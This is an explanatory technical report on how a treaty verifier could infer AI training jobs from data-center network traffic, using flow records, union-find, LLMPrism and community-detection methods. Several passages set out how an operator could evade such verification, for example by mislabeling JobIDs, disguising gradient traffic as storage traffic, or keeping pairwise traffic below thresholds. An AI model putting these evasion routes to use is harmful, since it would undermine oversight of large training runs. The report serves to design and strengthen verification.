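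Hu and colleagues improved the estimates by adding records of which customer rented which machines and assuming that different customers' machines did not communicate. On a test network with ten racks and about 300 servers, their method accurately inferred about 80% of the matrix entries, compared with less than 60% for two established methods. The assumption is circular for a verifier trying to find out whether supposedly separate machines are communicating.

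These tests used ordinary data center traffic, and the flow matrix for training traffic could be easier or harder to infer. Each accelerator has few partners and the pattern repeats, which limits the plausible matrices. But accelerators doing the same work send nearly equal amounts, as in the four-accelerator example, and equal totals make it harder to work out which accelerators are paired.

### Spreading packets over many paths

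Totals on the links between switches also depend on how the network chooses paths. In a common layout, servers connect to *leaf* switches and every leaf connects to every *spine* switch, so traffic between two leaves can go through any spine. Older Ethernet networks usually send all of a flow's packets through the same spine. AI networks increasingly use *packet spraying*, which spreads each flow's packets over all available spines. *FlowPulse* (Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that InfiniBand networks have long used packet spraying and that Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom now deploy it on Ethernet.

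If one endpoint sends d bytes to another on a different leaf, and f of the s spines have a broken link to either leaf, each remaining spine carries

**d/(s − f)**

A 1 GB transfer split evenly across 16 working spines sends 62.5 MB through each. All of a leaf's links to the spines then carry about the same amount, so the verifier learns little more from their 16 counters than the leaf's total traffic. If each flow took a single path instead, the counters would differ and the verifier could rule out more of the possible matrices.

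With packet spraying, a tap covering all the links of one spine would capture about a sixteenth of every transfer between leaves, instead of all of some flows and none of others. That sample is about 2,000 times denser than one taken at a rate of 1 packet in 32,768. The verifier would still miss traffic between servers on the same leaf.

Spraying can also distort flow records. Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* that an Ultra Ethernet sender influences a packet's path by changing a number in the position where other protocols put the source port. Many monitoring tools treat each combination of addresses and ports as a separate flow, so they could record one transfer as thousands of flows. Adding up the bytes by source and destination address alone avoids the problem.

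Krebs and colleagues use the formula to find faulty links. Their system starts with a known traffic matrix, calculates how many bytes should arrive at each port during an all-reduce, and reports a fault if the actual number differs by more than 1%. In simulations with 32 leaves and 16 spines, it reliably detected a link that dropped 1.5% of its packets. A verifier could do the same calculation for a declared set of jobs. If no fault explained a mismatch, it would suggest undeclared traffic. But a match would not confirm the declaration, because one ring and two pairs can produce the same totals.

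### Encryption and virtual networks

A tap can supply a flow matrix even when packets are encrypted, because their addresses remain readable. Ultra Ethernet's optional encryption, for example, covers the data and most of the headers but not the addresses.

Virtual networks can also make it harder to tell accelerators apart. Cloud companies often give each customer a private network by wrapping the customer's packets inside other packets, a technique called tunneling. The outer packet has the addresses of the two ends of the tunnel. If the tunnel starts in a server's network card, the outer address still identifies the card. If it starts at the rack's switch, the outer address may identify only the switch. A tap beyond that switch would then show all the rack's accelerators as a single node, unless it can read the inner packets.

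The inner addresses can also be ambiguous, because two customers can use the same private address for different machines. A verifier who overlooked this would treat the two machines as one node and falsely merge their jobs. The verifier therefore has to record the customer's network number from the tunnel header along with the address, and needs a table linking both to a physical accelerator. The Ultra Ethernet specification leaves tunnels to equipment makers, so the details will vary between sites.

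### The cost of finer timing

Hu and colleagues read their counters every five minutes. If a training step takes ten seconds, each reading combines 30 steps, and a link that is full for one second in ten looks the same as one that is constantly 10% busy. Some traffic bursts are far shorter than a step. Zhang et al. (2017), in *High-Resolution Measurement of Data Center Microbursts*, found that 90% of the bursts they measured in production data centers lasted 200 microseconds or less.

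Reading counters more often produces much more data. Eight-byte counters on 10,000 ports, one per port, produce about 23 megabytes a day when read every five minutes and about 69 terabytes when read every 100 microseconds. Sampling 1 packet in 32,768 on a full 800 Gbit/s link yields a packet about every 1.3 milliseconds, so the samples can't locate the start of a transfer much more precisely than that.

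Coarse timing is enough to work out which machines communicated with each other if the records identify both ends of each transfer. Precise timing matters much more when a verifier has only link totals, because ports that are repeatedly busy at the same moments may belong to the same job. A later section examines this clue.

### Job identifiers in packets

Ultra Ethernet packets carry a 24-bit JobID that identifies the job they belong to, which might seem to make all this inference unnecessary. When a packet arrives, the receiving network card looks up the JobID in a table of the jobs running on that server to find the process that should get the data. The JobID also serves as permission to write to that process's memory. Hoefler and colleagues say that a trusted entity therefore has to assign it, and SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks* describes a trusted service on the network that creates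 and ends jobs.

With an honest JobID, a verifier could separate two jobs that share a server. It could also help with the storage server that falsely joined two jobs in the earlier example. Ultra Ethernet uses a different addressing mode for services such as storage and marks it with a bit in the header, so a verifier could set that traffic aside before looking for connected groups.

However, JobIDs are assigned by an entity that the data center's operator trusts and the verifier does not. The protection is meant to keep one job from interfering with another's memory, and does little to stop an operator from mislabeling its own jobs. An operator that wanted to pass off a run on 8,192 accelerators as 32 jobs of 256 could give each group its own JobID and exchange gradients between groups under a thirty-third, since one server can take part in several jobs. It could also disguise the exchange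 as storage traffic. A verifier who sorted packets by JobID would find 32 permitted jobs and some miscellaneous traffic, but a verifier who used only the addresses would find that all 8,192 accelerators were connected.

A verifier should therefore treat a JobID as the operator's declaration and check it against the rest of the traffic. For example, it could list the addresses that use each JobID, then look for large or regular transfers between supposedly separate groups. Krebs and colleagues propose having communication software label the packets of each all-reduce with the training step number. The label would make steps easy to identify, but it calls for the same caution because the operator controls the software that writes it.

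Many taps will not be able to read a JobID. Ultra Ethernet's encryption covers the header that contains it, and the specification lists encryption as required for cloud AI and optional for dedicated training clusters. Ultra Ethernet is also only one of several ways to carry AI traffic. Slides from Broadcom (2026) list it alongside RoCE, MRC and Google's Poseidon.

### Public traffic traces

Researchers can test grouping methods on a few public records. The most relevant comes from Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute, which has released network traffic and training logs from a cluster of 2,000 Nvidia A100 accelerators on a 200 Gbit/s leaf-and-spine network. Anyone can download them after completing a short survey, under a license that allows reuse with credit. A researcher can group the accelerators into jobs using the traffic alone, then check the result against the logs, as far as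 the logs show which machines each job used.

An older collection, *Data Set for IMC 2010 Data Center Measurement*, has wiring layouts and link counters from three data centers, with packet traces available on request for two of them. It predates modern AI training, so it is better suited to testing traffic-matrix estimation than methods for finding training jobs. A researcher could also thin out the Zhejiang packets or reduce them to link totals, then measure how many more false merges and false splits a method produces as the data becomes less detailed.

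## Grouping accelerators by who exchanges traffic with whom

The simplest way to find jobs in a flow matrix is to put two accelerators in the same job whenever a chain of flows connects them. Each job is a connected component of the communication graph. Accelerators on opposite sides of a ring never exchange data directly, but the rule still groups them because flows between their neighbors connect them. The rule ignores how much data each pair exchanged and when, so the records only have to identify both ends of each transfer.

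Byte counters don't meet even that requirement, as the previous section showed. For example, on the cluster described in *SAKURAONE* (2026), switch counters could not separate the traffic of jobs that shared switches.

### Finding components with union-find

*Union-find* is a standard algorithm for this task. It keeps every accelerator in exactly one set and stores each set as a tree, in which each member points to a parent and the member at the top, the root, identifies the set. *A Randomized Concurrent Algorithm for Disjoint Set Union* (2016) describes the classic version, which works like this when applied to flow records:

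1. Put each accelerator in a set of its own, with itself as the root.
2. Take one flow record. Starting from the source, follow the parents up to the root, then do the same from the destination.
3. If the two roots differ, make one the parent of the other, which merges the two sets. If they are the same, change nothing.
4. Repeat for every record. Accelerators with the same root form one component.

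Suppose the records show flows from A to B, C to D, B to C and D to A, and none involving E. The first record creates the set {A, B} and the second creates {C, D}. The third merges the two sets because B and C have different roots. The fourth changes nothing because D and A already have the same root. E stays in its own set.

Long chains of parents slow the search, so programmers use two techniques to keep them short. Union by size, the version that *Simpler Analyses of Union-Find* (2023) examines, puts the root of the smaller set under the root of the larger. An accelerator then moves a step farther from its root only when its set at least doubles in size, which can happen at most 11 times among 2,880 accelerators. Path compression points each accelerator visited during a search directly at the root, which shortens later searches.

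With both techniques, m operations on n accelerators take time proportional to at most

**m × α(n)**

where α is the inverse Ackermann function. This function grows so slowly that its value is at most 4 for any practical n, according to *Geometric Sparsification of Closeness Relations* (2020). The running time is therefore almost proportional to the number of records. An ordinary laptop could group 100,000 accelerators with four partners each in about a second, so computing power is no obstacle for a verifier.

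Union-find can also process records as they arrive, which suits a tap that cannot store everything. However, it cannot easily undo a merge, so a verifier who later learns that one flow was only a health check has to start again without that flow. It is safer to add up the bytes for each pair and remove the doubtful pairs before looking for components.

### LLMPrism's method

LLMPrism, which Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong published in May 2025, applies this rule to a working cluster. They built it to diagnose slow training on a platform with hundreds of internal users and partner organizations. The platform's engineers could see the network but not inside the customers' jobs, so they first had to work out which accelerators were training together.

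The method assumes that accelerators exchange data over the network only with members of their own job. It runs union-find on one minute of flow records to find connected components. If the assumption holds and the records are complete, no component contains accelerators from two jobs.

A component can be smaller than a job because tensor-parallel traffic usually stays inside a server and never reaches the switches. Without those links, a job often appears as several components spread over the same servers.

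LLMPrism therefore lists the servers that each component uses and joins the components whose lists match exactly. It measures the match by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of servers on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them:

**J(P, Q) = |P ∩ Q| / |P ∪ Q|**

The similarity is 1 only when the lists are identical. Two components that both use servers 1 and 2 have a similarity of 1, so they become one job. A component on servers 1 and 2 and another on servers 2 and 3 share one server out of three, so their similarity is 1/3 and they stay separate. This matching fails for some placements, as a later section explains. After finding the jobs, LLMPrism uses timing to identify training steps and types of parallelism.

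### An example with four servers

Suppose a site has four servers, numbered 1 to 4, each with accelerators a, b, c and d. Job X runs on servers 1 and 2 and job Y on servers 3 and 4. In both jobs, each server holds one tensor-parallel group. Job X uses data parallelism between its servers, while job Y uses pipeline parallelism. In one minute, the taps record these flows:

| Pairs that exchanged data | Data per pair |
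|---|---|
| 1a–2a, 1b–2b, 1c–2c, 1d–2d | 60 GB |
| 3a–4a, 3b–4b, 3c–4c, 3d–4d | 8 GB |

The amounts are invented, but their ratio is the 7.5 to 1 that *MonkeyTree* gives for data-parallel and pipeline traffic in a Llama model.

Union-find starts with 16 sets and merges two of them for each pair, which leaves eight components of two accelerators. Matching the servers then produces the jobs:

| Components | Servers used | Job |
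|---|---|---|
| {1a, 2a}, {1b, 2b}, {1c, 2c}, {1d, 2d} | 1 and 2 | 8 accelerators |
| {3a, 4a}, {3b, 4b}, {3c, 4c}, {3d, 4d} | 3 and 4 | 8 accelerators |

Without server matching, the verifier would report eight jobs of two accelerators, a false split of both real jobs.

A verifier could get the same answer more simply by treating each server as a single node, but two jobs sharing even one server would then merge. This may not happen often. On the Alibaba Cloud platform that Liu, Qian and colleagues describe in *SkeletonHunter* (2025), about 83% of containers (packages of a customer's code and software, each with its own accelerators) had eight network cards, normally a whole server's worth. The rest could share a server with someone else's job. LLMPrism's matching is less likely to merge separate jobs because it requires the whole list of servers to match.

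Taps placed between racks leave a similar gap. A ring that spans several racks produces exactly one flow between racks for each rack it spans, according to the abstract of *MonkeyTree* in *Program Details*, the program of the 2026 SIGCOMM networking conference. Suppose a ring passes through four racks, each with several servers. The accelerator that receives data from the previous rack is usually not the one that sends data to the next, and the taps miss the links inside the rack that connect them. Union-find would find four isolated pairs, each on a different pair of servers, so matching by server would not rejoin them. The verifier would have to treat each rack as one node and accept more false merges.

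### The test on 2,880 accelerators

LLMPrism tested the method on one minute of records from 2,880 accelerators and found 19 jobs, averaging about 150 accelerators each. It reports 100% accuracy, based on manual checks with the internal customers who ran the jobs.

This is good evidence that one minute of addresses can be enough to find ordinary jobs on a real network. It is much weaker evidence about the error rate, because 19 jobs is a small sample. A method that got one job in seven wrong would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. The jobs also came from a single cluster, so the result reflects one operator's choices about storage, monitoring and placement.

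The customers were also cooperative. They had no reason to disguise their traffic, and the team could ask them for the right answer. A treaty verifier might instead get its answers from an operator that is disguising its traffic.

The kind of cluster may matter even more. A virtual network like the one in Alibaba's cloud keeps different customers' traffic apart, which enforces LLMPrism's assumption, at least between customers. A company that trains on its own cluster has less need for such barriers and may let any machine contact any other. A verifier looking for very large runs would probably spend most of its time on these company-run clusters.

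One minute is a sensible window for ordinary training. Liu and colleagues report that a training step typically takes about 30 seconds, so a minute should contain at least one complete step. A much longer window would include accelerators that had moved from one job to another, since more than half of the containers on Alibaba's platform lasted less than an hour. However, large jobs sometimes took up to ten minutes to start all their containers, so a one-minute window during startup could miss part of the job. Groups that exchange updates once an hour would also look separate in most one-minute windows. A verifier could use short windows to find the basic groups, then search longer records for occasional large transfers between them.

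### Later systems

Most later systems that analyze training traffic start with a list of jobs. SkeletonHunter, for example, monitors more than 40,000 accelerators and about 2,000 jobs at once. Alibaba cannot see how customers have divided up their models, so the system infers which network cards exchange training data from their regular bursts of traffic. But Alibaba already knows which containers belong to the same job, because its software creates them. From March to August 2024, the system found 4,816 network failures with 98.2% precision and 99.3% recall. Those rates are for detecting faults and can't be used as the accuracy of identifying jobs.

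*Mycroft* (2025) traces the dependencies between transfers from inside the communication software, which a verifier could not do without the operator's help. LLMPrism's test therefore seems to be the most direct published evidence that flow records alone are enough to identify jobs. The lack of more direct evidence is not very surprising, because a data center operator normally schedules the jobs and has little reason to rediscover them.

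### How shared services merge jobs

LLMPrism's assumption fails whenever non-training traffic connects two jobs. If the records are complete, a single stray edge is enough to merge the jobs. In the four-server example, if a health check passed from 2a to 3a and the taps also captured traffic inside servers, union-find would group all 16 accelerators into one job.

With that traffic hidden, a single small health-check packet joins {1a, 2a} to {3a, 4a}, creating a component that uses all four servers. Its server list no longer matches the others, so LLMPrism's method would report three jobs of six, six and four accelerators, the result of one false merge and two false splits.

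These errors add up quickly because the rule follows chains of links. Wrongly linking 1% of job pairs at a 50-job site would create about 12 false links, as calculated in an earlier section. If the links fell at random, they would reduce the 50 jobs to about 38 groups, most of them containing a single job. At 4%, there would be 49 false links, and about 40 of the 50 jobs would typically end up in one group.

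Monitoring services can link every server in a data center into a single group. *Measurement-based Resource Allocation and Control in Data Centers* (2024) describes Pingmesh, a system that measures the round-trip time between every two servers. In a data center with 2,048 servers, that is about 2.1 million pairs. Newer systems probe more selectively, and *D-Pingmesh* (2026) reports 17.7 times fewer probing tasks than Pingmesh on a network of that size. That reduction would do little to help a verifier, because 2,047 well-placed links are enough to connect 2,048 servers.

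Storage traffic is a bigger problem because it can be as heavy as training traffic. Many data centers keep it on a separate network, but some do not. Several designs in the SIGCOMM program use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. Among them, STORM schedules RDMA traffic on networks that carry both storage requests and training collectives, and DualPath speeds up chatbots by moving stored data over the network that connects the accelerators.

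The operator may also move a job between servers. MonkeyTree does this to relieve congestion, copying the job's state directly from one server's memory to another's. If a different job then takes over the old server within the same window, the copy links the two jobs.

Grouping is harder when switches do some of the arithmetic. In designs such as EPIC and HyNA, both in the SIGCOMM program, accelerators send their gradients to a switch, which adds them up and returns the total. If the flow records list the switch as the destination, it connects every job that uses it in the traffic graph. Removing the switch from the graph would separate the jobs, but it could also leave the accelerators within each job unconnected.

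### Filtering out stray edges

A verifier can remove many stray edges by looking at ports, volume and repetition. RoCE, a common form of RDMA on Ethernet, sends its data in standard internet packets that ordinary tools can inspect, as Avesani and colleagues point out. These packets always use port 4791. Keeping only packets on that port would remove monitoring traffic that uses other protocols, but not storage traffic or health checks that also use RDMA.

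A volume filter removes pairs that exchange little data, and a repetition filter removes pairs that exchange data only once or twice. They catch different things:

| Traffic between jobs or through a shared server | After port filter | After volume filter | After repetition filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health checks over ordinary protocols | Gone | Gone | Stays |
| Health checks over RDMA | Stays | Gone | Stays |
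| Reading training text over RDMA | Stays | Usually gone | Stays |
| Saving a checkpoint over RDMA | Stays | Often stays | Usually gone |
| Moving a job over RDMA | Stays | Stays | Gone |

Requiring both high volume and regular repetition would usually remove everything in the table. It would also remove traffic from low-communication training if the exchanges were too rare to count as repetition.

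It is often better to leave storage servers out of the graph entirely, which a verifier can do after inspecting the building and learning which addresses belong to storage. The graph would then miss any gradients that an operator passes through a storage server, or weights that a reinforcement-learning job legitimately sends that way. The verifier can use byte counts to limit how much could have passed. Suppose a group of eight accelerators reads 400 megabytes a minute from storage. The gradients of a 10-billion-parameter model take up 20 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so one uncompressed set would take 50 minutes to arrive. That is far too slow for ordinary training, though not necessarily for low-communication training.

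An operator could also hide training traffic in whatever a filter excludes, for example by using a different port or protocol. A verifier should therefore measure how much traffic it has excluded, since a few megabytes of unexplained traffic can't carry many gradients but a few terabytes could.

### Choosing a volume threshold

Raising the volume threshold trades false merges for false splits. Suppose every pair of accelerators in the four-server example exchanges 3 kilobytes of health checks a minute, and each accelerator reads 50 megabytes of training text a minute from the same storage server. The verifier has left that server in the graph. LLMPrism's method would then give these results:

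| Minimum data per pair per minute | Links that remain | Jobs reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | One job of 16 |
| 1 MB | Storage, pipeline, data-parallel | One job of 16 |
| 1 GB | Pipeline, data-parallel | Two jobs of 8 (correct) |
| 10 GB | Data-parallel | One job of 8, two of 4 |
| 100 GB | None | Four jobs of 4 |

At a threshold of 10 GB, job Y loses its pipeline links and splits in two. Its accelerators still form groups of four because those in the same server have matching server lists. Pipeline links are generally the first real training links to disappear as the threshold rises, because they carry much less traffic than data-parallel links.

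Any threshold between 50 megabytes and 8 gigabytes groups the accelerators correctly here, so the verifier wouldn't need to choose one precisely. However, checkpoint traffic could leave no threshold that works. For a trillion-parameter model, the weights and optimizer state total about 14 terabytes, or 13.7 gigabytes from each of 1,024 accelerators. If two jobs of this size saved to the same storage server in the same minute, a threshold high enough to separate them would also cut the 8-gigabyte pipeline links within each job.

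The effect of missing edges also depends on the shape of the traffic. A ring stays connected if one edge is missing but splits if two are, while a tree splits if any edge is missing. A traffic threshold is more likely to split a ring than an occasional missing record is, because the ring's edges carry nearly equal amounts of traffic and tend to fall below the threshold together.

A false split could conceal a large run, so a verifier should start with a low threshold and investigate the large groups that appear. Raising the threshold in stages would show which groups stay connected across a wide range of thresholds and which depend on a few links that carry little traffic.

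Even a low threshold can miss heavy traffic between groups if it applies only to individual pairs of accelerators. Suppose an operator divides one large run into two groups of 1,024 accelerators and pairs each accelerator with a partner in the other group. If each pair sends 0.9 gigabytes a minute in each direction, every link between the groups falls below a 1-gigabyte threshold. Together the links carry about 920 gigabytes a minute each way, enough to exchange the 16-bit gradients of a trillion-parameter model roughly every two minutes. After finding the groups, the verifier therefore has to add up all the traffic between them, including traffic on the links the threshold discarded.

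## Grouping accelerators by the weight and pattern of their traffic

In some data centers every machine exchanges at least a little data with every other, so grouping them by connected components would put them all in one job. A volume threshold can remove this light traffic, but the right threshold varies from site to site. *Community detection* methods keep all the traffic and look for groups whose members exchange more with each other than with the rest of the network. Researchers have used these methods on social networks, proteins and power grids. The most popular one makes serious errors on training traffic, even though the methods seem well suited to finding jobs.

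### Modularity

That method searches for the grouping with the highest *modularity*, a score that compares the traffic inside each group with the amount that chance would put there:

**Q = Σ[L_c/m − (d_c/2m)²]**

The sum runs over all groups. The total traffic in the graph is m, the traffic inside group c is L_c, and d_c is the sum of its members' traffic totals, which counts traffic inside the group twice and traffic leaving it once. The first term is the share of all traffic that falls inside the group. The second is the share expected if every accelerator kept its total but its partners were random. Putting everything in one group always scores 0 because both terms equal 1.

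Suppose two jobs have four accelerators each. Every pair within a job exchanges 10 GB, and every pair in different jobs exchanges 0.1 GB. Connected components would report one job of eight, but modularity finds the right answer without a threshold:

| Grouping | Q |
|---|---|
| One group of eight | 0 |
| Two groups of four (the real jobs) | 0.49 |
| Four groups of two | 0.08 |

A large graph has too many possible groupings to score every one, so programs use shortcuts. The *Louvain* algorithm starts with each accelerator in its own group and moves accelerators one at a time to whichever group raises Q the most. When no move raises Q further, it treats each group as a single node and repeats the process.

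Louvain sometimes moves an accelerator that was the only link between two parts of its old group, leaving those parts in one group but disconnected from each other. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) found that up to 16% of Louvain's groups were disconnected and up to 25% were badly connected. The paper's *Leiden* algorithm re-examines each group, and can split it, before treating it as a single node. Leiden guarantees connected groups and runs faster, so a verifier should prefer it. However, it can maximize the same score as Louvain, and for training jobs that score is a bigger problem than badly connected groups.

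### How modularity splits a ring

Modularity worked in the example because every accelerator exchanged data with every other in its job. Traffic in real training jobs is much sparser. *Rail-only* (2023) calculated the traffic for several GPT models and found that over 99% of accelerator pairs exchanged nothing.

Suppose 1,024 accelerators form a single ring in which every link carries the same amount, and there is no other traffic. Cut the ring into arcs of k accelerators. Each arc keeps k − 1 links, and its members' totals add up to 2k links' worth of traffic. For a ring of n accelerators, the score is

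**Q = (n/k) × [(k − 1)/n − (k/n)²] = 1 − 1/k − k/n**

| Grouping | Q |
|---|---|
| 512 arcs of 2 | 0.50 |
| 128 arcs of 8 | 0.87 |
| 32 arcs of 32 | 0.94 |
| 8 arcs of 128 | 0.87 |
| 2 arcs of 512 | 0.50 |
| The whole ring | 0 |

The correct answer gets the lowest score in the table. A verifier using modularity would report 32 jobs of 32 accelerators instead of one job of 1,024, a false split that could hide a large run. Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, derive the same formula, with its peak at √n groups. They also say that a score above 0.3 or 0.4 usually indicates real groups, so the verifier would have confidence in the false split.

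Adding other jobs to the graph helps only slightly. A ring of n accelerators stays whole if the site has more than n²/4 equally busy links, or 262,144 for this ring. The number of pieces the ring is split into therefore depends partly on how much unrelated work the site is running.

Schaub, Delvenne and colleagues (2011), in *Markov dynamics as a zooming lens for multiscale community detection*, found the same error in experiments. When they weakly linked five rings of 20 nodes, modularity produced eight groups and Infomap, another popular method, produced 18. With two rings of 50 nodes, modularity produced ten groups. *A bi-directional approach to comparing the modular structure of networks* (2020) also found that both methods break up rings.

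Schaub and colleagues explain the error with a walker that moves randomly from node to node, following busy links more often. Modularity favors groups that the walker is likely to still be in after one step. A walker in an arc of 32 accelerators rarely leaves in one step, so the arc looks self-contained. Their remedy, called *stability*, lets the walker take more steps, so that it leaves any arc but stays in the ring. The method recovered all five rings over a wide range of walk lengths.

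Stability might work less well on a large job, because the time a walker takes to spread around a ring grows with the square of the ring's size. For 1,024 accelerators, that is tens of thousands of steps. If the job sent even one byte in 10,000 to other jobs, the walker would usually leave before getting around the ring. Still, a verifier can check for a warning sign that Schaub and colleagues suggest. If the reported groups are long chains rather than compact clusters, the method has probably split a larger group.

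### Merging small jobs

Fortunato and Barthélemy are better known for showing the opposite error, merging groups that are really separate. Their example has 30 groups of five nodes, with every pair inside a group linked and a single link from each group to the next. The 30 real groups have a modularity of 0.876, but merging them into 15 pairs raises it to 0.888. In general, maximizing modularity merges two groups joined by one link if each has fewer than about √(m/2) internal links, a threshold known as the *resolution limit*.

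For example, if 2,048 accelerators form 128 rings of 16, the limit is 32 links, so two of these rings would merge if a full-strength link joined them. A stray link is usually much weaker, and would merge them only if it carried at least a quarter as much traffic as a ring link. Health checks are too light to do this, but checkpoint traffic might be heavy enough.

Many programs let the user multiply the second term of the formula by a *resolution parameter*. Lowering it produces fewer, larger groups. But *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) shows that no setting removes both errors when group sizes vary widely.

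A verifier may be able to choose the less harmful one. Suppose it lowers the parameter just enough to keep the ring of 1,024 whole, and every ring link at the site carries 60 GB a minute. Two jobs of 16 would then merge if they exchanged more than about 120 MB a minute in total, and two jobs of 1,024 would merge if they exchanged more than 480 GB a minute. That is a reasonable compromise for a verifier looking for large runs, though the right setting depends on the size of the job it hopes to find.

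### Parallelism groups inside a job

Besides rings, jobs that combine several kinds of parallelism also cause problems, because some of their links are much busier than others. A method that looks for accelerators exchanging heavy traffic may find the groups within such a job instead of the whole job.

Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UB-Mesh*, break down the traffic for a model with two trillion parameters at Huawei. Tensor parallelism and sequence parallelism, a related technique that divides long texts among accelerators, produced about 97% of it. Most of that would normally stay inside a server or rack. The rest was as follows:

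| Type | Volume | Share of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 51.2 GB | 51% |
| Data | 44.5 GB | 44% |
| Pipeline | 4.9 GB | 5% |

The links between pipeline stages therefore carry only about a twentieth of the traffic that taps outside the servers might record. Suppose such a job has four equal stages and is alone in the graph. Grouping the whole job together gives a modularity of 0, while grouping each stage separately gives 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, so a method that maximizes modularity would report four jobs. It would still split each job in half if the site had twenty such jobs, but not if it had forty. These results assume that each stage is a compact group. If the stages were large rings, the method might also split them.

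Changing the weights can help with some of these errors. *Tolerating the Community Detection Resolution Limit with Edge Weighting* (2009) reports that edge weights can ease the resolution limit. For training traffic, a verifier might weight each link by the logarithm of its bytes, which makes an 8 GB pipeline link count almost as much as a 60 GB data-parallel link. But a 3-kilobyte health check would then count about a third as much as the data-parallel link, and there may be a thousand times as many health checks.

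A better approach is to expect smaller groups nested within larger ones. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) maps the traffic of a 102-billion-parameter model training on 128 accelerators. Most of the traffic stayed within small groups, and only a little crossed the whole cluster. A verifier can find these levels by lowering the volume threshold in stages and recording when the groups merge. With complete records, tensor-parallel groups would typically appear first, then pipeline stages, whole jobs, and finally the entire building.

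The verifier then has to decide which level is the job. One clue is how sharply traffic drops between levels. If data-parallel pairs exchange 60 GB a minute, pipeline pairs 8 GB, and pairs that share only health checks 3 KB, the first drop is a factor of 7.5 and the second is a factor of more than two million. The job boundary is probably at the second drop.

The pattern of the links is another clue. In the layout Li and colleagues describe, each accelerator in one stage exchanges data with the accelerator in the same position in the next stage. The first and last stages also exchange a small amount of data to keep their copies of the model's word table the same. Four groups of equal size, connected in order by one-to-one links that carry equal amounts of traffic, are therefore very likely to be stages of one job. Two unrelated jobs that share a storage server wouldn't produce this pattern.

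An operator could obscure both clues by adding dummy traffic or using an unusual layout. Low-communication training would also make the gaps harder to interpret, because traffic between groups working on the same job could be nearly as light as background traffic.

### Grouping by similar role

Two accelerators that exchange no data with each other can still communicate with the same third parties. Network administrators use these shared partners to find machines with similar roles. In *Role Classification of Hosts within Enterprise Networks Based on Connection Patterns*, Tan, Poletto and colleagues measure the similarity of two machines by counting the partners they share. In their example, the sales staff's computers all contact the mail server, the web server and the sales database, so the method groups them together even if they never contact each other.

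Grouping accelerators by role, meaning by the partners they share, is the wrong way to find jobs. In a ring of four accelerators, A and C both exchange data with B and D, so they share two partners. A and B exchange data directly but share no partners. Grouping by role would put A with C and B with D, splitting the job in half. It could also group accelerators from unrelated jobs because they all read from the same storage server.

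A *stochastic block model* can find either kind of group. It assigns each node to a block and assumes that the chance of a link between two nodes depends mainly on their blocks. The members of a block might mostly contact each other, as the accelerators in a job do, or mostly contact another block, as the sales computers do with their servers.

Larroche (2022), in *Multilayer Block Models for Exploratory Analysis of Computer Event Logs*, fitted such a model to two weeks of simulated flow records between 1,220 computers inside a company and 200 outside it. The model found three internal groups and three external ones, and the internal groups matched the real division into workstations and servers. Larroche notes that the model could not distinguish large thefts of data from ordinary file transfers, because it recorded only whether and how two machines had communicated, not how many bytes they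 exchanged. A verifier would need a version that includes volume. Such a model would also be poorly suited to rings, because it treats the members of a group as having similar chances of contacting any given machine. In a ring, accelerator 1 always contacts accelerator 2 and never contacts accelerator 500.

Role methods could still help prepare the graph by identifying the storage, monitoring and control servers that a verifier may want to leave out. They might also separate trainers from generators in a reinforcement-learning job.

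### Minimum cut and conductance

A verifier may suspect that two groups of accelerators are running one job. A *cut* is a set of links whose removal would separate the groups, and the *minimum cut* is the one that carries the least traffic. Standard algorithms can find it because its traffic equals the largest amount that could flow between the groups if each link's capacity were its recorded traffic.

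A minimum cut avoids modularity's problem with large rings. Suppose a site has two jobs of 1,024 accelerators, each a ring whose links carry 60 GB a minute, and every pair of accelerators exchanges 3 kilobytes of health checks. To separate two accelerators in the same ring, the verifier would have to cut two ring links, which carry about 120 GB, however large the ring is. To separate two accelerators in different jobs, it would only have to cut about 3 GB of health checks. In very large jobs, however, the health checks can exceed the traffic on two ring links. They would total 300 GB between two jobs of 10,000 accelerators, so it's better to filter them out first.

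The size of the cut also limits how closely two groups of accelerators could be working together. At 3 GB a minute, or about 1.5 GB each way, the health checks would take 13 minutes to carry the 20 GB of gradients for a 10-billion-parameter model, which is far too slow for ordinary training.

*Conductance* measures the cut relative to the size of the groups:

**φ(S) = cut(S) / min(d_S, d_rest)**

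Here cut(S) is the traffic between group S and the rest of the graph, and d is the sum of the members' totals, as in modularity. According to *Flow-based Algorithms for Improving Clusters* (Fountoulakis, Liu and colleagues, 2020), low conductance suggests a bottleneck around a real group. In the example above, each whole job has a conductance of about 0.00003, compared with 0.002 for half of a ring. The whole job correctly scores lower, but 0.002 is still low enough to look like a real boundary. Half of a larger ring would score lower still, so no fixed cutoff works for all sizes. Conductance can also fall when a group absorbs an unrelated job, because the traffic between them no longer counts as leaving the group.

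Conductance may therefore be more useful for checking a known boundary than for finding one from scratch. Fountoulakis and colleagues describe algorithms that start with a proposed group and look for a similar one with lower conductance. They tested one on a graph with five groups of 20 nodes. Louvain often made a few mistakes, and the algorithm corrected all of them in the example they show. The groups were fairly dense, with links between about 30% of pairs, so this was an easier problem than a ring. A verifier could start with the operator's list of accelerators for a declared job. If the algorithm added 500 accelerators to that list, the verifier could ask the operator about them.

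### Tests on supercomputer traffic

Some of the best data on traffic patterns comes from scientific supercomputers. Programs there often communicate through the Message Passing Interface (MPI), a standard set of commands for sending data between processes. Whalen, Engle and colleagues (2012), in *Network-Theoretic Classification of Parallel Computation Patterns*, used 328 logs of these messages, collected for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The programs ranged from climate models to fusion simulations. The team turned each log into a graph and tested whether a computer could tell if two graphs came from the same program:

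| Method | Same program, correctly matched | Different programs, wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Look for one graph inside the other | 26.6% | 0% |
| Compare common patterns of four nodes, ignoring message type | 77.6% | 2.2% |
| Compare how often each process used each MPI command | 92.3% | 0.5% |

Exact matching did badly because the same program can communicate differently when its data or settings change. Comparing commands was the most accurate method and took less than two minutes, while finding the four-node patterns took days. But the command names came from monitoring software inside the programs, and a network tap would not normally record them, so the middle row is probably a better guide to what a verifier could achieve.

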